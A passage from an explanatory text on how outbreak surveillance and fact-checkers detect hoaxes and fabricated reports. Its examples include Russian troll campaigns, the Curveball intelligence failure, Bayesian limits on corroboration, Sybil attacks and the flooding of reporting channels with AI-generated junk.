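Arthur determined within about an hour that the Louisiana story was false, but he could not find out who was behind it. The authorities tried and failed to trace the phone numbers, and he thought it was a cruel prank. In March 2015, Lotan wrote that many of the accounts were Russian, but he could not identify who ran them.

Leaked emails helped Chen get further. A hacking group published them in 2014 and said they came from the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company that paid hundreds of people to post pro-Kremlin material under false names. One email listed some of the agency's English-language accounts. Chen followed the accounts that interacted with them and found one that had spent hours on 11 September posting about the Louisiana explosion. That account and most of the others in the hoax had posted through a tool called Masss Post,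 which Chen connected to a domain registered by a Mikhail Burchik. The leaked documents listed a man of that name as the agency's executive director. Burchik denied working there and suggested that the documents might refer to a different Mikhail Burchik, but the email address in the leak matched one on his website.

Later evidence supports this account. In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted the agency and 13 people for interfering in American politics. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, names Burchik as the agency's executive director from about March 2014. Prosecutors allege that two employees toured the United States, including Louisiana, in June 2014 to gather intelligence, and that another visited Atlanta from 26 to 30 November, two weeks before the Ebola hoax. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (2022), a study of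 accounts that Twitter had identified as state-backed, found that a group of them pushed the Columbian Chemicals hashtag on the day of that hoax.

The indictment is only an accusation, and St. Mary Now notes that it does not mention the Louisiana hoax. The trips match the hoaxes in place and time, but the prosecutors do not allege that the travellers prepared the hoaxes. The evidence for the agency's responsibility is therefore mainly the accounts and the posting tool. That evidence is strong, though no court has ruled on it. The accounts also link the agency to the turkey story. BuzzFeed News quotes Warren, a Clemson University researcher, who thought that the Russian accounts had started the story themselves.

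The motive is less clear. Arthur wondered whether someone wanted to see how the parish would respond. In an interview for Alabama Public Radio's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet*, Chen said he could only assume that the agency, which usually publicised American disasters, had begun to invent them.

### A forged letter about Ebola in Ukraine

A fake from October 2014 took far longer to expose. On 23 October, a Russian-language blogger reported an Ebola outbreak in Ukraine, citing a letter supposedly leaked from the Scripps Research Institute, an American biomedical research centre. An account apparently set up for the purpose posted the same story in English on a medical forum.

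A blogger who called himself Stanislav Melanich used a blue-tinted photograph of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny as his portrait. He belonged to an operation that investigators call Secondary Infektion, after a Soviet campaign that spread the story that the United States made the AIDS virus. According to *Early Experiments with Personas*, by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, the operation typically posted a forged document from an account it used only once, then had its longer-lived personas repeat the story in other languages. Several of those personas claimed to live in Germany or the United States but posted during Moscow office hours.

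Graphika contacted the alleged author, Professor Ollmann Saphire, who confirmed that the letter was a forgery. Anyone could have made the same inquiry in 2014. Graphika's account mentions events of spring 2020, so the exposure was published more than five years after the letter. Facebook had linked the blogger to the operation only in May 2019. Nothing in Graphika's account suggests that the letter deceived any health agency, and perhaps nobody thought it worth checking at the time.

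The professor's answer removed the only evidence offered for the outbreak. It did not prove that Ukraine was free of Ebola, because people can also forge documents about real events. Under WHO's normal procedure, that question would have gone to Ukrainian hospitals and laboratories. The answer also did not identify the forger. Graphika tied the blogger to the wider operation by several kinds of evidence but still described the operator as unknown.

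### A real outbreak that posts called staged

On the morning of 17 May 2026, as WHO was declaring an international emergency over Ebola in Congo and Uganda, an account on X posted a photograph of health workers in full protective gear boarding a ship. The caption said the scene was a film set and the workers were actors, and the supposed proof was a cameraman standing nearby without protection. Gounder, who has worked on outbreaks since the late 1990s, answered the post, apparently within a day or two, in *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Gounder wrote that the picture came from neither country. It appeared to show the evacuation, days earlier, of a cruise ship in Tenerife with hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents.

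The identification of the ship is tentative and rests on Gounder's word alone, but the post's argument fails even without it. A cameraman who does not touch patients does not need the gear that health workers wear, so the picture would not have been evidence of fakery even if someone had taken it in Congo. The evidence for the outbreak did not depend on photographs anyway. WHO's declaration cited eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital. Anyone staging the outbreak would have needed the cooperation of hospitals and laboratories in two countries.

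Gounder does not establish whether the person behind the account believed the caption, so this may have been a rumour rather than a hoax. The post was also one of many. Gounder's monitoring found 640 Ebola videos on three platforms within 48 hours of the first confirmed reports, with over 68 million views in total. A separate search for phrases such as "ebola bioweapon" and "ebola cover up" returned 50 videos with 2.6 million views. That search would have missed false videos that avoided those phrases and could have included some that debunked the claims, so it only roughly indicates how much false material there was.

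Claims of this kind can do physical harm. Gounder writes that false stories blaming foreigners for the virus contributed to armed attacks on treatment centres that killed health workers during Congo's 2018–2020 outbreak. Such claims can also mislead surveillance teams, because a screener who sees many posts calling a report fake may drop it on the strength of their number, although the posters know nothing about the patients.

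### Asking the person or place named

In Louisiana, New York and the Scripps case, someone the fake had named or described exposed the hoax (the plant, the city's health officials and the professor, respectively). Inspecting the fakes was more useful for working out who had made them. The posting tool, the reused accounts and a narrator's odd accent that recurred in several videos helped Chen connect the hoaxes to one another, but that took months.

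Contacting the people named in a hoax can expose it, partly because the hoaxer controls the material but not the people it mentions. Better wording and a better letterhead would have made the Scripps letter harder to fault, but the professor would still have denied writing it. Calling the blogger who posted it would have been useless, since he would have vouched for it. The hoaxers also had a reason to name real people and places, because a letter from an unknown scientist or a fire at an unknown plant would have impressed fewer readers.

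The checker has to find contact details independently of the report. The Louisiana text message told people to consult a company website, and the hoaxers had cloned several local news sites. Arthur reached the actual plant, but a resident who checked only the pages that the messages supplied could have found the story confirmed.

The known cases are also a biased sample. When a fake names nobody, there is no one to call, and the story may fade without anyone proving it false, as the Atlanta story seems to have done. Such fakes are less likely to appear in accounts of successful exposure, so these few cases probably make contact look more reliable than it is. Contact also fails when the person who answers is lying, as when a government falsely denies an outbreak to WHO.

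### Corrections by disease networks

The Louisiana and Atlanta hoaxes targeted social media users, journalists and politicians. Disease networks do carry false reports, and ProMED's volunteers helped refute some of them. But the published counts do not distinguish sources who were mistaken from sources who were lying, so they cannot be used to judge how well the networks handle deliberate fakes.

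WHO's procedure would probably have dealt quickly with an invented Ebola outbreak in Atlanta, because WHO would have asked a government with working laboratories about a named city. The Ukrainian letter would have taken longer to resolve if officials had searched the country for patients. Asking the professor would have been quicker, but a request to the health ministry alone would not have included that step.

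ProMED's subscribers seldom answered the unconfirmed reports that it published as requests for information, so an invented report could have remained an open question. HealthMap gathers news automatically, so a fake but working copy of a local newspaper's website could get into it, unless the software accepts only addresses that its operators already know.

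## Why many reports may amount to one source

A screener will usually trust a story found in three outlets more than a story found in one. That is reasonable if the outlets are independent, meaning that their reports do not derive from one another or from a common origin. Often, though, the same few people are behind all the reports. When H7N9 bird flu broke out in China in 2013, a student in Gansu province spread word that a local school had a suspected human case, and 34,000 people forwarded it. *Importance of Internet Surveillance in Public Health Emergency Control and Prevention* attributes the 32 false rumours it examined to 58 people.

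### How far a report should move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of a report in one line:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not. A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the report if the event happened, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event did not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the report was equally likely either way.

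Nine of WHO's 40 bird flu rumours from 2004 proved true, so the starting odds that a similar new rumour is true are 9 to 31, a probability of 22.5%. Suppose an outlet would report a true event with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.2 (both figures are invented). One report then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the starting odds to 27 to 31, or 47%. Three independent reports have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the starting odds to 243 to 31, or 89%.

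If the second and third outlets merely reprinted the first outlet's report, they would have done so whether or not it was true. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 47%. Someone who counted the three as separate sources would be almost twice as confident as they should be.

Multiplying the ratios is a shortcut that works only for independent reports. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, describes the more general approach of working out a single ratio for related pieces of evidence taken together. This avoids counting shared information twice, but can also make the evidence stronger. In the paper's example, two independent eyewitnesses tell the same unusual story. Either witness alone might well be lying, but two liars working separately would be unlikely to invent the same story.

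Two EpiCore volunteers gave matching counts of cholera cases in Zambia. They are unlikely to have each invented the same number, but they may have shared a source.

### When someone may have staged every report

Now suppose that, if there was no event, there is a 5% chance that someone staged all three reports, much as the Louisiana hoaxers did with their cloned news sites in 2014. Without an event, all three reports appear if someone staged them (0.05) or if nobody did and each outlet got it wrong on its own (0.95 × 0.2³ = 0.0076), for a total probability of 0.0576. If the event was real, all three outlets report it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore 0.216 / 0.0576 = 3.75 instead of 27, and the probability of a real event is 52% instead of 89%.

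Adding more outlets does not fix this. The table gives the probability that an event is real when every outlet a checker looks at has reported it.

| Outlets, all reporting the event | No staging possible | 5% chance of staging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 42% |
| 2 | 72% | 54% |
| 3 | 89% | 52% |
| 4 | 96% | 42% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 21% |

The last column falls because real outlets rarely all report the same event. Six of them would all report a real event less than 5% of the time, whereas a hoaxer can arrange complete agreement every time. A checker who does not know how many other outlets stayed silent could not draw this conclusion.

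The likelihood ratio has an upper limit in either case. The top of the ratio is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1. The bottom is at least h, the chance of staging, because staging alone would produce the reports that often. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/h, however many reports there are. If h is 5%, the limit is 20, which would raise the bird flu odds to at most 180 to 31, or 85%. To reach 99% by collecting reports, a checker would need a ratio of about 341, and so would have to be sure that h was below 0.3%. The studies of WHO's rumours do not record how many false ones were fabricated, so h cannot be estimated from them.

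Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. Using results from earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also allowed a small chance that the line-up was biased, in which case 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent and one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in an ancient Jewish rule under which a defendant condemned by every judge was acquitted.

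Their result assumes that a biased line-up reveals nothing about guilt. They point out that if a faulty test still distinguishes slightly between the two possibilities, confidence eventually rises again as results accumulate. A hoax can have the same weakness if the hoaxer controls some outlets but others remain free to investigate.

### Circular reporting and the source called Curveball

Circular reporting occurs when one claim reaches an analyst by several routes and so appears to confirm itself. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim that Iraq made them in mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". The WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush, later examined who these sources were in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

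The main source was an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), the CIA worked from DIA translations of German texts, and only one American official had met Curveball before the war.

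Three other people had supplied one report each. The first, another asylum seeker, withdrew his story in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice calling him a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again that July. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, and the commission found him problematic too. Yet on 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness account of the plants had been "corroborated by other sources".

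The CIA division chief who dealt with the German service told the commission that a German representative had warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He did not consider the warning especially important because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence. He said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". He said he later passed on his doubts to the CIA's director and deputy director, but Prados reports that both men denied being told.

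After the invasion, American forces found two trailers, which the CIA presented as probable weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified components like those he had described. His identification did not independently support his story, because he was the one judging whether the trailers matched it. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the war, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen and found no evidence of mobile weapons plants. The CIA formally declared his reporting fabricated in May 2004.

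Circular reporting is harder to spot when the original document turns up after the reports that drew on it. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* lists two CIA reports, from October 2001 and February 2002, that Niger had agreed to supply Iraq with uranium. The second included the supposed text of the agreement. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers about the same deal, which could easily have passed for new confirmation. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later examined the papers, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its earlier reports rested on the same forged papers, and recalled them.

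Exposing the forgery did not discredit every report that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*, a British inquiry found that Britain had credible intelligence from several different sources that it had. Exposing a forgery discredits only the reports that depend on it, so checkers have to know which reports those are.

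### Grading the source and the information

NATO members' intelligence services grade reports on two scales that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. They use a letter to rate the source, mainly on its past record, and a number to rate how likely the information is to be true, given everything else known.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
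| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A report that is probably true and comes from a fairly reliable source is rated C2. Analysts are supposed to choose the letter, which rates the source, separately from the number, which rates the report, because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true.

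The best accuracy rating, 1, depends on confirmation by other sources, so circular reporting can produce an undeserved 1. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked what a 1 would mean if a few sources confirmed one another by repeating the same highly improbable item. The scales have no rating for that situation.

Samet tested how 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course understood the grades. For each of 100 pairs of graded reports, they judged which report was more likely to be true, and they also gave numerical probabilities for the grades. Only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. The rest expected a good source to go with good information. Each officer gave fairly consistent numbers, but the numbers varied widely between officers, so a reader could understand a grade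 differently from the person who assigned it.

Samet also describes earlier research by Baker, McKendry and Mace on reports from an army field exercise. Fewer than half the reports carried both a letter and a number grade. Of those that did, 87% had a letter and number of matching rank, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2, so the grades did little to tell the reports apart. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's answer 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not help.

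Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in how people read the grades. They asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people without that training to rate graded information, some of it twice. Both groups were most consistent when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, and less consistent with combinations such as A5. A hoax passed on by a trusted channel is a mismatch of this kind, because it pairs a good source with bad information.

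The scales often can't be used to judge the sources that disease networks depend on. The acquaintance from a teachers' chat room who reported deaths in Guangzhou in 2003 had no record to judge, so the correct rating would have been F, which would not have helped anyone decide whether to investigate.

### Detecting copied reports

The simplest copies share their wording. *On the Resemblance and Containment of Documents* (1997), by the computer scientist Andrei Broder, describes a way to find them. Software splits each text into overlapping runs of a few words and measures how many runs two texts have in common. This finds a news agency story that fifty websites have reprinted, but it can miss one that a journalist has thoroughly rewritten.

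In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava compared the content of sources instead of their wording to detect copying. They relied on the fact that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared truths. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but they will seldom make the same mistake by chance, because there are many ways to be wrong.

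Their model can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose each source is wrong about 20% of items, each item has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its items from the other source. The likelihood ratios for copying are then:

| For one item, the two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
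| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Sharing one false answer is stronger evidence of copying than sharing a dozen true ones. Because the true answers are not known at the start, the software begins with a provisional guess and uses it to estimate how accurate each source is and which sources copy others. It then gives copied answers less weight, revises its guess and repeats the process until the results settle. Methods that estimate the truth and the quality of the sources together are called truth discovery. On listings from online bookshops, this method identified books' authors correctly more often than a simple majority vote.

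Dong and colleagues later tried to distinguish sites that copy another site directly from those that copy it through a third site or copy from the same origin, in *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships between Sources* (2010). This matters for rumours because two newspapers that don't copy each other may both rely on the same anonymous post.

These methods need many items from each source, because a pattern of shared errors takes time to appear. They would work well on hospital bulletins that various sites republish every week, but poorly on an hour-old rumour from accounts with no history. A human checker can still compare reports of a single story for shared errors. If two reports of an outbreak misspell the village's name in the same way or give the same impossible date, they probably share an origin. Editors who merge duplicate posts about an AI failure can look for the same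 signs.

### Detecting fake identities

One person can also pose as several witnesses, each with a different user account and a differently worded story. In his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, named this tactic after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He was writing about computer networks that protect themselves by storing data on several machines or asking several machines the same question. That protection fails if one attacker runs all of them.

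Douceur considered whether a network could detect such an attacker without a trusted authority to certify identities. The network could give every participant a puzzle that needed a computer's full power, so that one machine could not solve the puzzles of ten participants. But all the participants would have to solve their puzzles at the same time, and someone with ten times the computing power could still pass as ten. He concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

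Later researchers tried to use social connections instead. SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues presented in 2006, assumes that an attacker can create any number of accounts but can persuade only a few real people to trust them. The fake accounts would then form a group with few links to everyone else, as the fake Twitter accounts in the Louisiana hoax did.

Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied more than half a million fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011). Most had no links to other fakes and had blended in among ordinary users, so a method that looked for an isolated cluster would have missed them.

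Adler, Hitzig and colleagues return to Douceur's trusted authority in *Personhood credentials* (2024). They suggest that institutions such as governments could issue each person one digital credential, which would prove to a website that a real person was behind an account without revealing who. EpiCore did something similar on a small scale by having a programme manager check each volunteer's qualifications.

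Such a credential would limit how many accounts one person could run, but it would not make the account holders independent of one another. The Internet Research Agency paid hundreds of people to post, and each of them could have obtained a genuine credential. A checker would still have to ask how each witness learned of the event.

### Why a different kind of evidence counts for more

The limit of 1/h applies to any evidence that a single hoaxer could have produced. More reports do not raise it, because someone who can stage three can usually stage six, but evidence outside the hoaxer's control can. In the earlier example, three reports and a 5% chance of staging left the probability at 52%. Suppose a laboratory then tests one of the supposed patients, using a test that detects 80% of true cases and gives a false positive in 1% of people without the disease. A positive result has a likelihood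 ratio of 80 and raises the probability to 99%, while a negative one lowers it to 18%.

A laboratory test independently confirms a report only if a hoaxer had no influence over the sample and the test does not share a fault with the reports. If the person who made the claim also supplied the sample, the result still depends on the original source.

Checkers can also mistake further evidence from the same source for independent evidence. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts trusted Curveball partly because his descriptions were detailed and his designs were technically feasible. But the details came from him, and a competent liar would also describe a plant that could work, so checking feasibility could discredit his account but not corroborate it.

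The analysts did have one piece of evidence that he could not influence. Images of the site he had described showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile trailers used, and two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. The analysts dismissed it, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA similarly wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the plants were well hidden. If a search has some chance of finding a real plant, finding nothing should lower the odds that the plant exists, even if only slightly when it would be well hidden. By treating each failure as a sign of concealment, the analysts gave up the only evidence that could have shown their source was wrong.

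During the bird flu rumours of 2004, laboratory tests sometimes supplied independent evidence. On 8 February, a newspaper reported that a 14-year-old boy had died of a respiratory illness in Hong Kong after returning from Guangdong, in mainland China. Repeating the story in other newspapers would not have made it any more likely that he had died of bird flu. Samaan and colleagues record that tests for influenza A and SARS were negative, but that the results came 13 days after the report.

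## When false reports use up the capacity to check

The Hong Kong boy's case stayed open until his laboratory results arrived. Checkers have to do some work before they can dismiss a report, even one they doubt from the start. An attacker can therefore damage an early-warning system by sending reports that seem worth checking, even if they persuade no one that an outbreak has begun.

### How quickly a backlog grows

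Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple rule for this load, known as Little's law:

open cases = new cases per day × average days each case stays open

In 2004, WHO's Western Pacific office logged 40 bird flu rumours in 38 days, or about 1.05 a day. The rumours, true and false together, stayed open for an average of 7.8 days, so the office had about eight inquiries open at once.

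The false rumours that Samaan and colleagues recorded took an average of 9.3 days to refute. If someone had invented one more rumour a day, perhaps in a few minutes, and each had taken that long to refute, about nine more inquiries would have been open at any time, more than doubling the load to over 17.

The law gives long-run averages, but most of the rumours arrived in the early weeks, so the load probably peaked well above eight. An open inquiry also doesn't occupy anyone full time, since much of it is spent waiting for a ministry or a laboratory to answer.

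On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the delay that extra reports cause to all the others. In a standard model of a single checker, reports arrive at random and checks vary widely in length. The average time to finish a report is then 1 divided by the gap between the number the checker can handle in a day and the number that arrive. For a checker who can handle 2.5 reports a day (an invented figure), the model gives:

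| Reports arriving per day | Average days until finished |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.7 |
| 2.05 | 2.2 |
| 2.4 | 10 |
| 2.5 or more | Backlog grows without limit |

A true report waits in the same line, which gives a real outbreak more time to spread.

### Overloaded hotlines

Epidemics can overload a reporting channel without any attacker. In September 2014, Sierra Leone's government kept people at home for three days while volunteers went from house to house looking for Ebola. Miller, Sukalac and colleagues (2015), in *Use of a Nationwide Call Center for Ebola Response and Monitoring*, counted 3,299 calls to the national call centre during those three days. The centre could not hold callers in a queue, so calls that came in when every line was busy went unanswered and left no record.

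A week later, staff phoned 191 households that had reported a death or a possible case. Twelve percent of those reporting a death, and half of those reporting a possible case, had not received a visit. The staff chose the four districts for convenience, so the figures may not hold for the whole country. But the visiting teams in those districts clearly lacked capacity, and a false call that got through would have competed with calls about sick people for a visit.

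*Development of a set of community-informed Ebola messages for Sierra Leone* proposed a message asking the public not to make fake calls to the line because they disrupted the response. The researchers had to explain that this did not contradict another message, which told people to call about any illness. Warnings against false reports can also discourage people from making true ones.

South Sudan set up a similar hotline in case Ebola spread from Congo. Over 22 weeks in 2019, officers answered 2,114 calls and recorded 1,835 missed calls, which they had no money to return (Lopez, Shetty and colleagues, 2021, *Lessons learned from implementation of a national hotline for Ebola virus disease*). Thirty-six callers asked for money or phone credit, and 33 asked to join the Illuminati, a supposed secret society, apparently because the hotline's number was 6666.

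These calls were a smaller problem than the record-keeping. Callers reported symptoms in 346 of the answered calls, but officers logged only one as an Ebola alert, and they did not note whether the patient met the case definition. Lopez and colleagues recommend a fixed questionnaire covering the caller's location, symptoms and travel. It would also make hoaxers give details that someone can check.

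An ambulance service checks a report by sending an ambulance. In *Exploring the challenges to telephone triage in pre-hospital emergency care*, a dispatcher recalls sending one to a car crash that a caller had invented. Someone else then called about a cardiac arrest, no ambulance was free, and the patient went to hospital by car and died. This is one person's recollection, and the patient might have died anyway.

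### Poison reports and collective obfuscation

Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, classified the ways people can abuse a system that takes reports from the public. A poison report is a false report that operators believe, and it damages their ability to tell true reports from false ones. Exaggerated reports come from genuine users who overstate the urgency of their case to get priority. Overloading wastes operators' time without requiring them to believe anything. Callers stay silent, play music or connect two operators to each other.

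Laufer and Grupen use the term "collective obfuscation" for many people working together to make a system's information useless. Their model covers both attacks on a reporting system and the harm that people can do through one, and they regard some obfuscation as legitimate resistance.

Laufer and Grupen's example is VOICE, a US government hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants, which opponents spammed in 2017. They analysed 5,164 call logs with software that places texts of similar meaning close together. Spam calls fell into 34 topics, including extraterrestrials, while genuine calls fell into 13. Logs of more than 150 words were much more likely to be spam. Spam calls within a topic resembled one another, which suggests that callers were following shared campaigns.

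Laufer and Grupen concluded that the spammers had disguised their calls poorly. That conclusion follows partly from the method, because people sorted the spam from the genuine reports and would have counted a convincing fake as genuine. Laufer and Grupen expected convincing fakes to do more harm than jokes about aliens, and they warned that language models could produce such fakes in large numbers.

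### Fakes sent with a request to check them

Some campaigns target the people who check reports. *Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish software company CheckFirst, describes pro-Russian operators who fabricated graffiti, videos and screenshots and then asked newsrooms to check them. By 2024 they had contacted more than 800 organisations in nearly 2,400 tweets and over 200 emails. The operators also posted the fakes on Telegram channels and websites they controlled, so a journalist who searched for a second source would have found what looked like one.

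CheckFirst found more than 250 articles that debunked or mentioned the fakes. Each article took up a checker's time and showed the claim to new readers, so the campaign gained even when the checkers were right. The count does not show which other stories the checkers dropped.

In a later report, CheckFirst counted over 700 more emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024, many of them AI-generated or deceptively edited. It advises journalists to describe the whole campaign whenever they discuss one of its fakes. Recognising a campaign can also save work, because checkers who trace a batch of fakes to one origin can close them together.

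### Reports written with AI

Until recently, a plausible technical report took time and skill to write, which limited how many people sent one. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of research on software security reports, says that clear writing was often a sign of careful analysis, and that language models have made it a less reliable one. The same has happened in hiring, where Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites a study of five million cover letters in which the link between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by 51%.

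One of the best-documented cases of overload is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project invited anyone to report security flaws and paid for genuine ones. Its founder, Stenberg, estimated in early 2026 that 30–70% of submissions were AI-generated junk. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Copilot or Culprit?* that the share of submissions that proved to be real vulnerabilities had fallen below 5%. Curl ended the payments at the start of February.

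By spring junk reports had nearly disappeared, but the workload had grown, so even a perfect filter for false reports would not have solved the problem. In a 2026 blog post, *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and were taking almost all his time. By April the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, and many other reports identified ordinary bugs. In another post, *ignore the slop*, he writes that every report ran to hundreds of lines.

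Liu and colleagues measured the wider trend in 120,918 bug reports from 101 software projects, using language models to classify the reports and people to settle disagreements. AI was used in 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Reports were more likely to be valid when AI had helped to reproduce the fault, but using AI to write the report made no such difference. The people who maintain the software rejected 24% of the AI-generated demonstrations of a fault, compared with 5% of the others.

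Governments have had similar surges. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable sources blamed AI for a rise in the number or complexity of submissions. Some German social courts largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The paper does not claim that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT existed. Most of the 84 cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

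None of these counts comes from a disease network. Bug reports are also easier to check in one respect, because a maintainer can run the demonstration that comes with the report, whereas checking a villager's report of illness requires access to the patient.

### Defences and the lone first reporter

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once submissions persistently exceed what reviewers can handle, and recommends limiting how many reach them. In outbreak surveillance, such a limit could exclude the one person who has noticed something. A good test is whether it would have let through the 2003 report of deaths in Guangzhou, which came from an acquaintance in a teachers' chat room who had no credentials, no record as a source and no proof.

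Accepting reports only from vetted people would have excluded the acquaintance. The message reached ProMED because a doctor passed it on, so vetted people can be useful for relaying other people's reports. Demanding proof, which for an outbreak would mean a laboratory result, would also have excluded the acquaintance. The software project llama.cpp requires a working demonstration with every security report, and *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) notes that such rules reduce waste but make reporting harder.

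In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, according to *Flow-by-Flow*. Such limits mainly inconvenience honest people who report often, such as a district nurse during an epidemic, and do much less harm to a lone reporter who needs to send only one message. But a limit per person does little against a large number of people, or against one person with many accounts.

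Enforcing a limit properly requires some proof of identity, which may scare off a reporter whose government does not want the report made. Fees and identity checks are quick to introduce but may not stop a determined attacker. Schmitz and colleagues note that these measures mostly deter poorer and less digitally literate people, and a villager reporting deaths is likely to be both.

Reputation scores rank reports from newcomers last. In September 2025, curl received an accurate security report from a researcher its team had never dealt with. He then sent a long list of other possible faults, from which the team made about 50 fixes. A reputation score would have ranked his first report the same as any other stranger's. Attackers can also build a reputation, as the Louisiana hoaxers did by filling a Facebook page with ordinary news before the hoax. A network that uses scores could reserve part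 of each day for checking reports from unknown senders, although that part would be the easiest to flood.

Ranking reports by the harm they describe would probably have moved the Guangzhou message up the queue, since it described closed hospitals and deaths, but it would do little for a clinic's report of a few odd pneumonia cases. It also rewards exaggeration, because a hoaxer can always invent a higher death toll. Checkers can reduce these problems by also considering how long each check will take. A call to a named hospital may take minutes, and doing the quick checks first keeps down the number of unresolved reports.

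Checking a random sample of rejected reports shows how many genuine ones the other defences are wrongly rejecting. Responders in Congo rejected 163,409 Ebola alerts between 2018 and 2020, according to *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease*. Of these, 2,764 met the definition of a suspected case. That was only 1.7% of the rejected alerts, but more than one in seven of the 17,927 alerts that met the definition. Many of the patients in those 2,764 alerts may not have had Ebola, since other diseases share the symptoms in the definition.

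A random sample of 200 of those rejected alerts would have had a 97% chance of including at least one such case. A sample of that size would probably miss a single first report, since 200 checks have only a 2% chance of finding one real report among 10,000 rejected ones. Random checks therefore mainly show whether a filter is too strict. They also take time from other work, so the staff of a network under attack will be tempted to drop them just when its filters are strictest.

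### Alarm fatigue and planted false alarms

People who deal with false alarms every day may start to respond less to all alarms, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Some loss of confidence is reasonable. If nine of a channel's 40 reports have proved true, the next one has roughly a 22% chance of being true. If a hoaxer adds 40 false reports, that falls to 11%. But it is a mistake to let the channel's record outweigh specific evidence in a report, such as a named patient in a named hospital.

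Most alerts are negative even in a severe epidemic. *The Ebola virus disease outbreak in Tonkolili district, Sierra Leone* reports that laboratories confirmed Ebola in 10% of the district's 4,550 alerts in a year and ruled it out in 73.5%. The alerts still led to 454 confirmed cases, so a run of negative results does not prove that alerts are worthless.

Dismissing a whole category of reports is risky because its quality can change. Stenberg says many people still tell him to ignore security reports made with AI. Following that advice would have done curl little harm in 2025, but by mid-2026 curl would have been ignoring real vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers took fewer actions on bugs that AI had discovered. Fatigue is one possible reason, but the study does not establish it.

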